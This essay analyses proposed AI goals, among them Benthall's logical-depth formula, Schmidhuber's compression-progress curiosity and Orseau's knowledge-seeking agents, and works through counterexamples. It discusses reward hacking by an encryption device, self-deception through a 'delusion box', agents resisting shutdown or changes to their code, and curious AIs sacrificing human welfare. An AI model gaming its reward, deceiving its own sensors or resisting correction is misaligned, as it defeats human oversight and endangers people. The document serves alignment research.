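Suppose that computing present-day humanity from scratch takes 100 units of time, and that running its history forward for two thousand years takes another 200. The future then has a depth of 300 from scratch but only 200 relative to h. If machines instead erase everything human and cover the Earth with crystals that also take 300 units to compute from scratch, starting from h doesn't shorten the computation, so both depths are 300.

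D(u/h) would be finite even if something happened that nobody could predict from human history, such as an astronomical event, because the program can include whatever extra data it needs. One commenter thought it would be infinite in that case.

### From a ratio to a difference

Benthall began with a ratio:

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

Benthall wanted futures that were deep when computed from human history but less deep when computed from scratch. He thought that dividing by D(u), the depth from scratch, would penalize a machine that killed everyone and ran unrelated calculations. But those calculations take as long with human history as without it, so they add equally to the numerator and denominator and push the score towards 1, which he took to be its upper limit. The formula therefore rewarded futures in which humanity had made no difference.

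He noticed that something was wrong while answering a commenter called Manfred, and tried a second ratio:

(D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u)

The numerator is the time needed to reach the future by way of humanity, computing h first and then everything else from it. The denominator, D(u), is the time needed by the most plausible route. The ratio is about 1 if that route runs through humanity and higher if humanity is a detour, so a machine should minimize it, but Benthall proposed maximizing it. The formula also gives an enormous score to a universe so simple that D(u) is close to zero.

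After more criticism from Manfred, Benthall decided that he had got the formula wrong again. He considered minimizing D(u/h) alone, but saw that a machine could do that by flattening the globe. So he subtracted it from the total depth:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

This is the computing time saved by starting from h. Benthall said it was like the opposite of his original proposal, and it does reverse the ranking with the invented figures.

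| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First ratio | Second ratio | Difference g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Crystals replace everything human | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| The universe becomes almost featureless | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 101 | 0 |

Benthall defended g with a similar pair of futures. In one, human history continues for a couple of thousand years, and in the other, crystals mass-produce grey goo that spreads across the galaxy. A reader objected that people built the machine that made the crystals, so humanity is part of the crystals' history. Benthall answered, seemingly correctly, that this matters only if the most efficient way to compute the crystals includes computing humanity.

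Benthall was less sure that the most efficient computation would preserve what people care about, since it might select something inessential about them. His last version, g*, therefore replaces each depth with D*, an average running time over all the programs that produce the string, with more weight on shorter programs. He hoped this would give at least a marginal advantage to futures that continued every human process, including people's attempts to work out what they really value. As he described it, though, the average is infinite. Every string has programs that waste an immense amount of time before printing it, and as these programs get longer, their running times can grow much faster than their weights shrink. Averaging the reciprocals of the running times would avoid this, but he didn't specify the average in that much detail.

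Another reader doubted that either version would track human life, because brains and physical processes compute inefficiently and a shorter computation would probably bypass both. Benthall suggested measuring depth on a computer that simulates physics, which he thought would make it impossible to bypass physics. He accepted that the AI might move people's minds onto more efficient hardware.

### A ceiling on the score

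In the first thread, Benthall wrote down a rough rule that D(u/h) is at least D(u) − D(h), because knowing h can't save more time than h itself took to compute. So g can never be much higher than D(h), which is 100 in the example.

A future in which human history runs for another million years scores 100. So does a universe that contains a copy of human history to date (h) and nothing else of interest, because its depth is 100 when measured from scratch and almost zero when measured relative to h. The machine therefore has a reason to preserve h, but letting people add to it doesn't raise the score.

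Benthall seems to have expected more from the formula. He wrote that the depth of the universe ought to increase over time, and that a machine that minimized depth "will be trying to stop time". But g rewards extra depth only if it comes from h, and the copy already supplies all of that. Time doesn't guarantee extra depth either. Bennett (2016) claims only that the depth of a system's state increases initially and for some time afterwards.

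The first post mentions replacing h with newer descriptions as history goes on. That would raise the ceiling whenever humanity became deeper, so the machine would have a reason to let history continue. It would also have a reason to interfere with what counted as humanity, for example by filling human archives with the results of long calculations.

### Counterexamples from the two threads

Manfred first asked why a deep future should look like a human brain going on thinking. The machine could instead overwrite the brain with a program that solves logic puzzles, or make its neurons fire in a pattern that records how long various computer programs run before they halt. Benthall replied that this would raise D(u) and so lower the score, but he was mistaken about his first ratio. Under the final formula, a future in which puzzle solvers replace everything human does score zero. But if the machine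 keeps h in an archive, the archive alone brings the score to its maximum, and the machine can overwrite every living brain without lowering it.

Manfred then imagined people as the working parts of a computer. He noted that trainers could teach chimpanzees to carry out the steps of any calculation, and that a machine could use people in the same way. Benthall named this the Universal Chinese Turing Factory, after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them. He contrasted it with a "Montessori World" where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. In Benthall's view, only the art would depend on anything particular to humanity. Manfred saw no predictable difference in depth between the two at the level of physics, and Benthall began to doubt his own mathematics.

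The final formula doesn't exclude the factory. Its workers still have human bodies, brains and memories, so h saves about as much computing time as it would in the Montessori World. It is unclear how much of h would survive several generations of such work, but the machine could keep a record of whatever the workers lost.

Manfred also objected with an example about two spies. Alice uses a long string of random digits, which her headquarters also has, to encrypt a deep message. Bob, who doesn't have the digits, sees only noise, which is shallow. Similarly, a machine could hide deep calculations in small, random-looking changes to human artefacts, and the result would be deep relative to h but shallow otherwise. The first ratio would reward this trick, while g penalizes it because D(u/h) is then larger than D(u). Benthall answered that humanity is deep and not random, but this is only partly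 true, because people's genes and memories contain plenty of accidents that could serve as Alice's digits. He agreed with Manfred that the idea needed a toy model and a proof.

A reader of the second post suggested that the machine could freeze people in stasis pods while it superheated the moon. Benthall replied that a hot moon is disordered, not deep, so heating it would achieve nothing. He then strengthened the objection: the machine could freeze humanity and build intricate fractal goo, in which case D(u) would be high and D(u/h) would be about D(u) − D(h). He wasn't sure what followed and asked for a closer look at the mathematics. Subtracting D(u/h) from D(u) leaves about D(h), so frozen humanity surrounded by goo scores as high as any future can.

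In the first thread, someone asked why the machine wouldn't scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure vault, have robots kill every living person and then start over. Benthall answered that starting over would waste the computation already done by human history. If the vault helped humanity withstand disasters, he compared it to freezing sick people until doctors found a cure, and counted that as maintaining human existence. But people who pay to be frozen expect somebody to revive them, and the machine has no reason under g to revive anyone.

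The same reader pointed out that a machine could also make full use of human history by doing the opposite of whatever people would have done. Benthall said he hadn't thought of that. The formula can't exclude it, because once the machine has worked out what people would choose, reversing it takes hardly any more computation.

A reader gave the most exact counterexample. He said that maximizing g would mean scrambling h over and over and tiling the universe with the result. He compared this to key stretching, which protects a weak password by making each guess slower to test, for example by putting the password through a scrambling function many times. The final state would contain nothing recognizably human, yet it would be easier to compute with h than without it.

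Benthall replied that tiling would limit the universe's depth, and the reader's side answered that the machine could keep scrambling instead. Benthall also asked whether the scrambled data would be random, and therefore shallow. It need not be random, because a fixed scrambling rule adds very little to the length of a program. If the output is as long as h, its shortest program is nearly as short as h's. Nobody has ruled out shortcuts through many rounds of scrambling, but the machine doesn't need many rounds. One quick, reversible scramble keeps almost all of h's depth, so an encrypted backup of humanity would reach the ceiling.

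### Does h do all the work?

A commenter on the second post objected that h "is doing almost all of the work". If the programmers can supply a description of humanity, they could use it to tell the machine not to let humanity cease to exist, and leave out logical depth.

Benthall agreed that his derivation might be unnecessary if someone could program a machine to keep humanity alive. But he doubted that anyone could specify what is essential about humanity, so he proposed putting everything that might matter into h. The commenter replied that a rule to preserve humanity could use the same h. Such a rule might even be safer, because a machine maximizing g could concentrate on parts of h that nobody cares about.

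VAuroch, another commenter, thought that specifying h was the hard part. The programmers would have to provide it before the machine started, and if they knew everything it had to include, they would already have solved much of the problem of human values. Benthall hoped that if AI developed slowly, people could correct omissions. The reply was that people would have no better version of h to compare theirs with, and would probably notice only the large errors.

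The objection about h is correct, and the ceiling makes it stronger. The formula was supposed to improve on a preservation rule by favouring futures that continue human history over futures that merely store it, but it gives both the same score. Its remaining advantage is that it defines what it means for h to be lost. The commenter acknowledged this but thought it a minor help.

A simple rule to preserve h would not protect people much better, though. Because h is a description, a machine can preserve it by keeping the data. To protect living people, the programmers would have to define "living person" and make the rule apply to people rather than to records of them. Benthall had hoped to avoid that kind of definition.

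### Survival, welfare and self-direction under g

A machine that maximizes depth alone may replace people with anything deeper. Maximizing g is safer for human survival in one respect, because nothing unrelated to humanity can make up for the loss of h. But g protects information about people more reliably than it protects the people themselves, because storing a description of eight billion people takes less land, energy and matter than keeping them alive.

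Welfare hardly affects the score. A commenter on the first post feared that people might produce the most depth when pain made them think frantically, so the machine would create many people and torture them. The ceiling on g removes that incentive but gives the machine no reason to relieve pain. The same commenter asked whether the formula could distinguish a future in which he stubbed his toe from one in which he didn't. Benthall thought this was irrelevant because humanity survives many stubbed toes. But the commenter asked because, if a formula can't rank small, familiar outcomes, nobody can test it on a weak AI first to see whether people's lives improve.

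A reader of the second post suspected that human freedom would be inefficient under g, and that people would end up drugged in pods while screens and speakers fed them carefully selected information. Benthall replied that he was trying to describe what a machine would maximize if it wanted people to be free. He thought people's choices were among the most computationally complex things they do, so a machine seeking depth would want them to keep choosing. Even if choices are that complex, g does not count the depth that new ones would add.

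Benthall said that he was mainly interested in practical questions, and that superintelligence was mostly a distraction from them. One was how to build better libraries for capturing human existence, so that a supercontroller would have as much data as possible. A supercontroller maximizing g would have less reason to preserve the people themselves as the library became more complete.

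## Schmidhuber's compression progress and the AI scientist

Benthall's formula scores the state of the universe, so a machine could reach the top score by locking up an archive and then doing nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA in Lugano, has a theory of curiosity in which an agent earns reward only when it improves its own description of what it has observed. An archive that the agent has fully understood therefore gives it no further reward.

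Schmidhuber is best known as a co-creator of long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that large technology companies adopted for speech recognition and translation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that as a teenager he wanted to solve the riddles of the universe, but then decided it would be grander to build a machine that became a better physicist than he could ever be.

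### Saved bits as a reward

Schmidhuber describes the history of science as a history of compression progress, in which scientists find shorter descriptions of data that people already had. Kepler noticed that the recorded positions of the planets lie on ellipses, so somebody who knows the ellipse doesn't have to store every position. Newton covered planets and falling apples with one law, and Einstein accounted for the small deviations that Newton's law didn't explain.

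In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber turned this into a design for a machine with two parts. A compressor looks for shorter descriptions of everything the machine has observed, and a controller decides what the machine does next. They work in a loop:

1. The machine stores every observation, action and reward. Schmidhuber writes that "the data is holy", because the machine has no other basis for knowing anything about the world.
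2. It spends some of its computing time on improving the compressor.
3. Whenever the compressor gets better, the controller receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. The controller learns by trial and error which actions lead to further savings, and chooses those.

The reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is the machine's whole history so far, p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after the improvement, and C is the number of bits each needs to describe h. Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise the machine would lose reward whenever it looked at something new, simply because there was more to describe.

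The appendix of *Driven by Compression Progress* defines C as the length of the program that reproduces the history. A second version adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so halving the time counts as much as saving one bit. The controller tries to maximize expected total reward over the rest of its life. Designers can add an external reward for tasks they want done, but Schmidhuber also defines "optimal pure curiosity behavior", in which saved bits are the only reward. The three tests should be applied to an AI with only that goal.

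### A string of 900 digits

Suppose the machine has recorded 900 binary digits, 001 repeated 300 times, and that a 40-bit program can generate them. At first the compressor does not detect the pattern and stores every digit.

| What the compressor has found | Bits needed for the 900 digits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | None |
| One digit in three is a 1 | About 826 | About 74 |
| The block 001 repeats 300 times | 40 | About 786 |
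| Nothing more | 40 | 0 |

If another 900 digits arrive and the pattern holds, the machine only has to change the 300 in its description to 600. The old compressor can do that as well as any new one, so the machine gets no further reward however long it watches. Its total reward is 860 bits, and the most it could have got from 900 digits was 900. To get more, it has to find new data with patterns it doesn't yet know.

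If the digits had come from coin flips, the compressor would have found no pattern and the machine would have received no reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot that can see soon predicts everything in a dark room and can predict nothing on a screen of white noise. Both are boring to it because neither lets it compress any further. He explains taste in music the same way. A listener is tired of the song she has just heard ten times and can't find the pattern in one with unfamiliar rhythm and harmony, so she picks something in between.

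Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received reward for prediction errors. Noise always produces errors, so such an agent could keep watching it forever. In 1991 he rewarded improvements in prediction instead, and in 1995 he and two colleagues used information gain as the reward.

Rewarding compression progress is quite different from valuing depth. Vidal and Delahaye's AI could go on computing the digits of pi indefinitely. Schmidhuber's machine would get a large reward for discovering that a short program produces the digits it had been storing one by one, but almost none for the digits after that.

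### What Schmidhuber expects AIs to do with people

In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber does not discuss what a curious machine would do to people. He assumes that a better understanding of the past helps an agent with its other tasks, and he ignores the possibility that curiosity might do harm and "kill the cat".

He was more direct in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview on LessWrong. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, he answered that the chance was low for the next few months. He also quoted one of his papers, in which he wrote that all attempts to ensure there will be "only provably friendly AIs" seem doomed. He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, users will give their AIs many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. In his view, physics and the supply of resources will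 then determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good.

Schmidhuber's claim concerns the whole population of AIs. Somebody might still prove that one AI was friendly, but it would share the world with others that weren't. One reader replied that whoever finds the recipe shouldn't publish it. Another saw a tension with Schmidhuber's belief that an AI could well improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, since an AI that far ahead might never face competitors. In his remark about survivors, Schmidhuber also confuses being good with winning. If AIs that made paperclips outlasted all the others, they would promote paperclips, but that wouldn't make paperclips worth more than people.

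By December 2017 Schmidhuber was more reassuring. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicted that AIs would become smarter than people within a few decades and would be "super interested in us" and in their own origins for as long as they didn't understand life and civilization. He has also said that AI scientists will want to protect life while it fascinates them. But he told The Hindu that in the long run AIs would be much more interested in one another. He expected them to move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth, and to have little or nothing to do with people.

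The interviewer asked whether people could go extinct as the Neanderthals did. Schmidhuber said no, arguing that people are much smarter than frogs but don't want to exterminate them, and that there are still plenty of frogs. He then granted that people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. That concession largely undermines the comparison. About two in five amphibian species are now at risk of extinction, largely because people, without any hostility toward them, have cleared or polluted their habitats.

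Schmidhuber also argued that people should fear only those who share their goals, because they have to fight over them, and that this is why man's worst enemy is man. But AIs and people would both need energy, land and materials, whatever their goals, and in 2011 Schmidhuber himself expected resources to determine which AIs prevailed. The two interviews can be reconciled if they describe different AIs, but then his 2017 reassurance applies only to curious AIs, and his 2011 argument implies that users will build many other kinds.

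Fascination alone doesn't lead to protection, either. In the same 2017 interview, Schmidhuber compared teaching ethics to an AI with raising children, who learn through curiosity and exploration but are punished by their parents when they burn ants with a lens. The children are fascinated by the ants, yet their parents have to stop them from doing harm. In his theory, the punishment is a negative external reward, and a purely curious machine has no external reward. He added that nobody can prove that an AI brought up this way will always do the right thing, especially if it is smarter than its parents.

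### How long the interest would last

The reward formula measures progress only after the machine has made it. But a controller has to choose what to study beforehand, when an undiscovered pattern looks just like noise. In May 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber asked in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* whether the record of past discoveries helps with that choice.

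They imagined plotting the length of the shortest known description of some data against the effort spent finding it. The line is mostly flat and drops at each discovery. They then proved how likely another drop is, given the line so far. This depends mainly on the stagnation length, which is roughly how much more complicated the machine's attempted explanations have become since the last one that worked. They measure this length in bits, and each additional bit about halves the chance of another discovery, so ten bits cut it roughly a thousandfold. The number and size of earlier discoveries hardly affect this chance.

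The result depends on what sort of data the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect considerably more progress if data from short programs are common than if all strings of the same length are equally likely. They expect practically no further progress if data that take a long time to compute are rare, because the machine would already have found any quick explanation. The proofs also involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so the researchers ran every short program in three very simple computing systems (about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs) for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress predicted further progress in these experiments too.

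A machine that followed this rule would drop a subject once it stopped making discoveries, which can happen long before it understands the subject. If it studied humans for a long time without a breakthrough, it would move on to something more promising, even if it still didn't understand most of human nature. Schmidhuber had already written in his 2008 paper that the agent also gets bored with things it could learn to compress if other things would take less effort.

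Herrmann and Schmidhuber also give people some reason for hope, though they don't present it that way. They suspect that the rule fits richly structured subjects badly, because a long run of discoveries is unlikely to end suddenly. Their examples include biological systems, which they call "an almost endless well of regularities" where each discovery uncovers new puzzles. In 2017 Schmidhuber had talked as if AIs would one day finish understanding life. If there is always more to discover, AIs might stay interested in life for much longer.

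But the same list includes the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that a very short program can draw, and Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules produce moving patterns on a grid. A machine can study both on a computer without keeping anything alive. For people to be safe, human life would have to remain more rewarding to study than anything else the machine could do with the same resources, and nothing in the 2026 paper suggests that it would.

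### A billion encrypted zeros

Yudkowsky thought that a machine with this goal would need neither life nor science. He told the story in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published in abridged form as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. By his account, Schmidhuber said at an early Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI, that the only goal anyone needs to give a powerful AI is to increase the compression of data about its environment. Yudkowsky replied that building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would satisfy this goal much better than science.

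Suppose the device takes a billion zeros and encrypts them with a random 256-bit key. The output looks like a billion coin flips. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so the machine can't find the right one by trying them, and it has to store all billion bits. Then the device prints the key. Now the machine can describe the same output with the key, the input (a billion zeros) and the encryption program, which might take 10,000 bits. This saves just under a billion bits. With the next device it saves slightly more, because it already has the encryption program.

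An ordinary computer can encrypt a billion bits in well under a second. A human genome contains about six billion bits, so running the device seven times would give the machine more reward than completely explaining one person's genome could.

The trick works only on a machine with limited computing power. The encrypted string's Kolmogorov complexity was low from the start, since a short program that contains the key produces the whole string. A machine with unlimited computing power would find the key at once and could gain no more than the key's 256 bits. But Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power, because only they can be surprised by a pattern in data they already have.

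It is doubtful that Schmidhuber ever made the proposal that Yudkowsky attributes to him. His web page, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, dates the talk to 3 October 2009 in New York and gives its subject as the principle behind curiosity and creativity. An attendee who wrote about the Summit for Discover called it probably his favourite presentation and was still thinking about its arguments on novelty and patterns. Neither account mentions morality or safe AI. In the paper that Schmidhuber had revised six months earlier, curiosity mainly helps agents whose real goal is to solve problems set by someone else. Two years later he called guaranteed friendliness a lost cause. He may have gone further on stage, but it seems more likely that he was explaining curiosity and that Yudkowsky mistook this for a plan for what an AI should value. The objection stands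 either way, since anyone could give an AI this goal.

### Would the builder of the device still earn anything?

A machine that builds the device knows that the output is only zeros. If it also picks the key itself, it has nothing left to learn. It stores all its own actions, so the key is already in its history, and a good compressor would shrink the output as fast as it arrived.

A slower compressor might take a while to connect the key with the encrypted output, and the controller would benefit from the delay. This is possible because Schmidhuber's design separates the part that acts from the part that learns. He writes that the controller has a motive to invent things that the compressor "does not yet know but can easily learn". Zeros encrypted with a key stored in the machine's records fit that description well.

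In Yudkowsky's version, the device generates the key where the machine can't see it. The machine then lacks only the key, but can't compress the output without it. Its reward when the key appears depends on what counts as the compressor. In Schmidhuber's appendix, the compressor's performance is the length of a program that reproduces this particular history. The old program contains a billion random-looking digits and the new one contains the key instead, so the machine's reward is nearly a billion bits every time.

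The compressor could instead be a general method, like gzip, that the machine applies to everything it has recorded. After the first device, the method would include trying any new key on earlier data. When the second device prints its key, the old method compresses the full history as well as the new one does, so the machine gets no reward. The machine could get around this by inventing a slightly different cipher for each device, so that the method can always be improved a little. Yudkowsky's trick therefore works indefinitely on the first reading and takes somewhat more effort on the second.

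### Changing the formula

The simplest fix is to penalize the machine for data as they come in. It would lose a billion bits of reward when the device's output arrived and regain slightly less than that from the key, for a small net loss. But everything else it observed would also reduce its reward, so it would do best to sit in the dark room.

Designers could also refuse to reward the machine for compressing data it had produced itself. That would rule out the device, but it would also rule out most of what Schmidhuber wanted to explain, because scientists produce their own data by running experiments, and painters produce theirs by painting.

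A better repair comes from Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target.) They propose scoring the machine on a fixed test that it can neither choose, distort nor inspect. If E is the average number of bits the machine's model needs for an item on the test, the reward at each step is

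r = E_before − E_after

Suppose the model needs 5 bits per item at the start and 2 at the end. The rewards then add up to 3, whatever happened in between. Learning the device's key earns nothing because the device's output isn't on the test. The negative rewards also matter, because if the designers counted every loss as zero, the machine could collect a reward each time it forgot and relearned a fact.

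Mittal and Gupta proved that the total can't exceed real improvement on the test, and a computer checked the core of the proof. The exception is a test with a finite set of items, where the total can exceed real improvement by a margin that shrinks as the test grows. In their experiments, a reward based on the machine's own choice of data overstated its progress on the sealed test about fortyfold, and Schmidhuber's formula also uses the machine's own data.

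The repair stops the machine from fooling itself but gives it no reason to treat people well. Somebody has to write the test, much as somebody had to write Benthall's description of humanity. If the test contained questions about people, the machine would have a reason to find the answers by any means, and no reason to preserve people once it had the answers. The proof also assumes that the test stays sealed, and a very powerful AI might open it.

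### People as a source of patterns

Under the original formula, a purely curious AI would have some reason to keep people alive at first. People are complicated and keep producing new books, languages and technologies, so an AI that killed them would lose later discoveries about them. But the AI stores everything it observes and could go on finding patterns in its records of people after they died. It would weigh what it still expected to learn from living people against what it could do with their land and energy. A few seconds of the encryption trick would give it more compression progress than studying one person's genome. Human survival would then depend on the AI failing to notice the trick, or on its designers having blocked the trick and left the AI with nothing more interesting than people to study.

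The AI's reward would not directly include people's welfare. Pain counts in the formula only if it produces patterns that the AI doesn't yet know. A village where people live contentedly, much as their grandparents did, would soon offer the AI little new to learn, whereas a famine or a war might show it behaviour it had never seen. Designers could add an external penalty for harming people, but a penalty of 1,000 points would do little to deter an AI that could earn a billion by other means.

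The early years would probably be the most dangerous for human self-direction. People are less predictable when they do as they like, which might give the AI a reason to watch without interfering, but it could learn about them much faster by controlling what happens to them. The AI would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off because, as Schmidhuber points out, an agent that maximizes its reward over the rest of its life takes into account that it may be able to extend that life.

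Once the AI lost interest, people might get control of their lives back. If Schmidhuber is right that such AIs will leave for space, people could then run the Earth as they pleased. But that would depend on the AIs leaving before they used up what people need, and having no use for the Earth afterward.

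## Knowledge-seeking agents: the mathematics of an AI that only wants to learn

Yudkowsky's encryption device works only on a machine with limited computing power. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist then at AgroParisTech, worked with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on the mathematics of curious agents without that limit. Nobody can build these agents, because they consider every world that a computer program could describe. They are still useful for judging curiosity as a value, since any harm they did would come from their goal, not from poor reasoning.

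Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that learns about an unknown world while collecting as much reward as it can, which someone or something else must supply. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) removed this outside reward and gave the agent the single goal of exploring its whole world as well as possible. Such agents learn and plan just as AIXI does and differ from it only in what they value, as Aslanides explains in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates them.

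### Every computable world

The agent acts, the world returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. In this theory, a world is a program that takes the agent's actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next observation. The agent begins with all such programs and gives each a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the world's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Simpler worlds therefore start out more likely, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. After every observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the worlds that gave it a higher probability.

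Leike and Hutter define two agents that use these weights to decide what to do. In slightly simplified notation, the entropy-seeking agent gives a plan π the value

V_H(π) = −Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

and the information-seeking agent gives it the value

V_I(π) = Σᵥ wᵥ Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

Here e is a possible series of observations from now until the end of the agent's lifetime, wᵥ is the current weight of world ν, and ν(e) is the probability that ν would produce e if the agent followed the plan. The agent's prediction, ξ(e), is the average of ν(e) over all worlds, weighted by wᵥ.

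The first value is the Shannon entropy of what the agent expects to see, so it is high when the agent can't predict its observations. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects its beliefs about the world to change. It equals the first value minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent already knew which world it was in. In worlds where nothing happens by chance, no entropy would remain and the two values are equal.

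### Two hypotheses and a fair coin

Suppose an agent thinks a new drug is equally likely to be poisonous or harmless. A test that always gives the right answer would remove the agent's 1 bit of uncertainty, so it is worth 1 bit to either kind of agent.

A second test is right 90 per cent of the time. Whatever the result, the agent ends up 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis. Its remaining uncertainty is that of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits, so it has gained about 0.53. The formula gives the same answer:

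0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53

The entropy seeker still values this test at a full bit, because positive and negative results are equally likely beforehand. It counts the uncertainty caused by the test's errors as information to be gained.

Now suppose the agent flips a coin it knows to be fair. Every world it still believes possible gives heads a probability of one half, and so does its own prediction. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0. The information seeker gets nothing from the flip, but the entropy seeker gets 1 bit from it and from every later flip.

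| Experiment | Bits for the entropy seeker | Bits for the information seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, first time | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect test, second time | 0 | 0 |
| 90 per cent test, first time | 1 | 0.53 |
| 90 per cent test, second time | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Each flip of a coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 |

If the second test's errors are independent and the agent can repeat it without limit, the information seeker's expected total never exceeds 1 bit. But the entropy seeker keeps gaining about 0.47 bits per test from the errors, long after it knows whether the drug is poisonous.

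Orseau's 2011 agent can mistake noise for information. In Muehlhauser's 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". A noise source that makes all possible observations equally likely gives the highest possible entropy, so no discovery could give the agent a reason to leave it. An entropy seeker with such a source would need people only to leave it and the source alone.

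### What the agents are sure to learn

In any computable world without chance, both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the value of what they do approaches the best value still available to them. That can be less than the best value available at the start. For example, an agent that falls into a pit counts as optimal if it learns as much as any agent could from the bottom.

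Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, proved further results about the information seeker that also hold in worlds with chance. The agent does not treat noise as information. It learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, whereas an ordinary agent with the same starting beliefs is guaranteed to learn only how well its own plan works. It also avoids inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn.

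These results are mildly reassuring. A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from an experiment whose result it can already predict, so it has no reason to start a nuclear war just to confirm that the bombs would destroy cities. It might still run harmful experiments whose results it can't predict.

The proofs assume that the real world is one of the computable worlds and that the agent has unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter showed that a real program could keep revising a guess about the next action and would eventually settle on an action that was nearly the best. But nobody could be sure when it had settled.

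Small changes to the definitions can also change what the agent does. Some of the programs that represent worlds may halt, after which the agent observes nothing. Leike and Hutter give an example with two worlds and two actions. The first action would reveal which world the agent is in, but has a 90 per cent chance of ending it. The second teaches the agent nothing and has a 50 per cent chance of ending the world. Under an early form of the entropy-seeking formula, the first action scores 0.43 and the second 0.5, so the agent chooses to learn nothing. The standard formula corrects this by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, which amounts to assuming that another observation will always come. The entropy seeker then picks the informative action and ignores the 90 per cent chance that everything ends.

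### The delusion box

An agent that values a reward signal may find it easier to tamper with the signal than to earn it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would do this. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can send the box any program, and the box uses that program to change what the agent observes.

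"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four agents that can each use a "delusion box", which replaces what the agent observes with whatever it chooses. A reinforcement learner would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward forever. An agent with a goal to reach would use it to make the goal appear achieved, if that was quicker than achieving it. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it to show itself something monotonous. Only the knowledge seeker would gain nothing from the box, because it already knows what its own program will output, and leaving the box on would stop it from learning about the world outside.

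Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked by manipulating the environment. He thought it might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

As the encryption device shows, this depends on the agent's unlimited computing power. It also depends on the agent having no source of randomness within reach, because the paper's knowledge seeker prefers high-entropy observations and would be satisfied by a box that showed it static. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by arguments, not as theorems.

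"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, since it is the only one of the four agents it compares that does what its designers intended. People might not benefit from that. A machine absorbed in its delusion box needs only to protect itself and the box, but a knowledge seeker is interested in every part of its environment, including people.

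### What the agent does to survive

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. The reinforcement learner with a delusion box now behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because it can get maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact.

The knowledge seeker also protects its code, since a damaged agent would choose its experiments badly. Ring and Orseau describe it as somewhat more timid than before. But survival alone isn't enough, because an intact agent that learns nothing scores nothing. A pure survival agent may give up exploring. If an action briefly deletes its code, the agent may never try that action again, even if it later becomes harmless.

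Anyone who tried to switch off the knowledge seeker or give it a kinder goal would be interfering with its code. Ring and Orseau suggest that their goal-seeking agent might protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A knowledge seeker could do the same, choosing whichever method let it learn the most.

### Why thorough exploration is fatal

An agent can't avoid a danger it doesn't know about. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that collect reward and explore enough to guarantee that they eventually perform optimally in any computable world. Assuming that the real world offers no way to get nearly the highest reward forever, they proved that such an agent, with probability 1, ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy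 itself. They explain the second term with the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action ten times, with poor results, and never tries it again.
2. There is a computable world that matches the real one up to this point, but in which an eleventh attempt brings the highest reward forever.
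3. Nothing the agent has seen tells the two worlds apart. Since it has to end up performing well in both, it must make the eleventh attempt, and then by the same argument a twelfth, and so on without end.
4. If every attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question.

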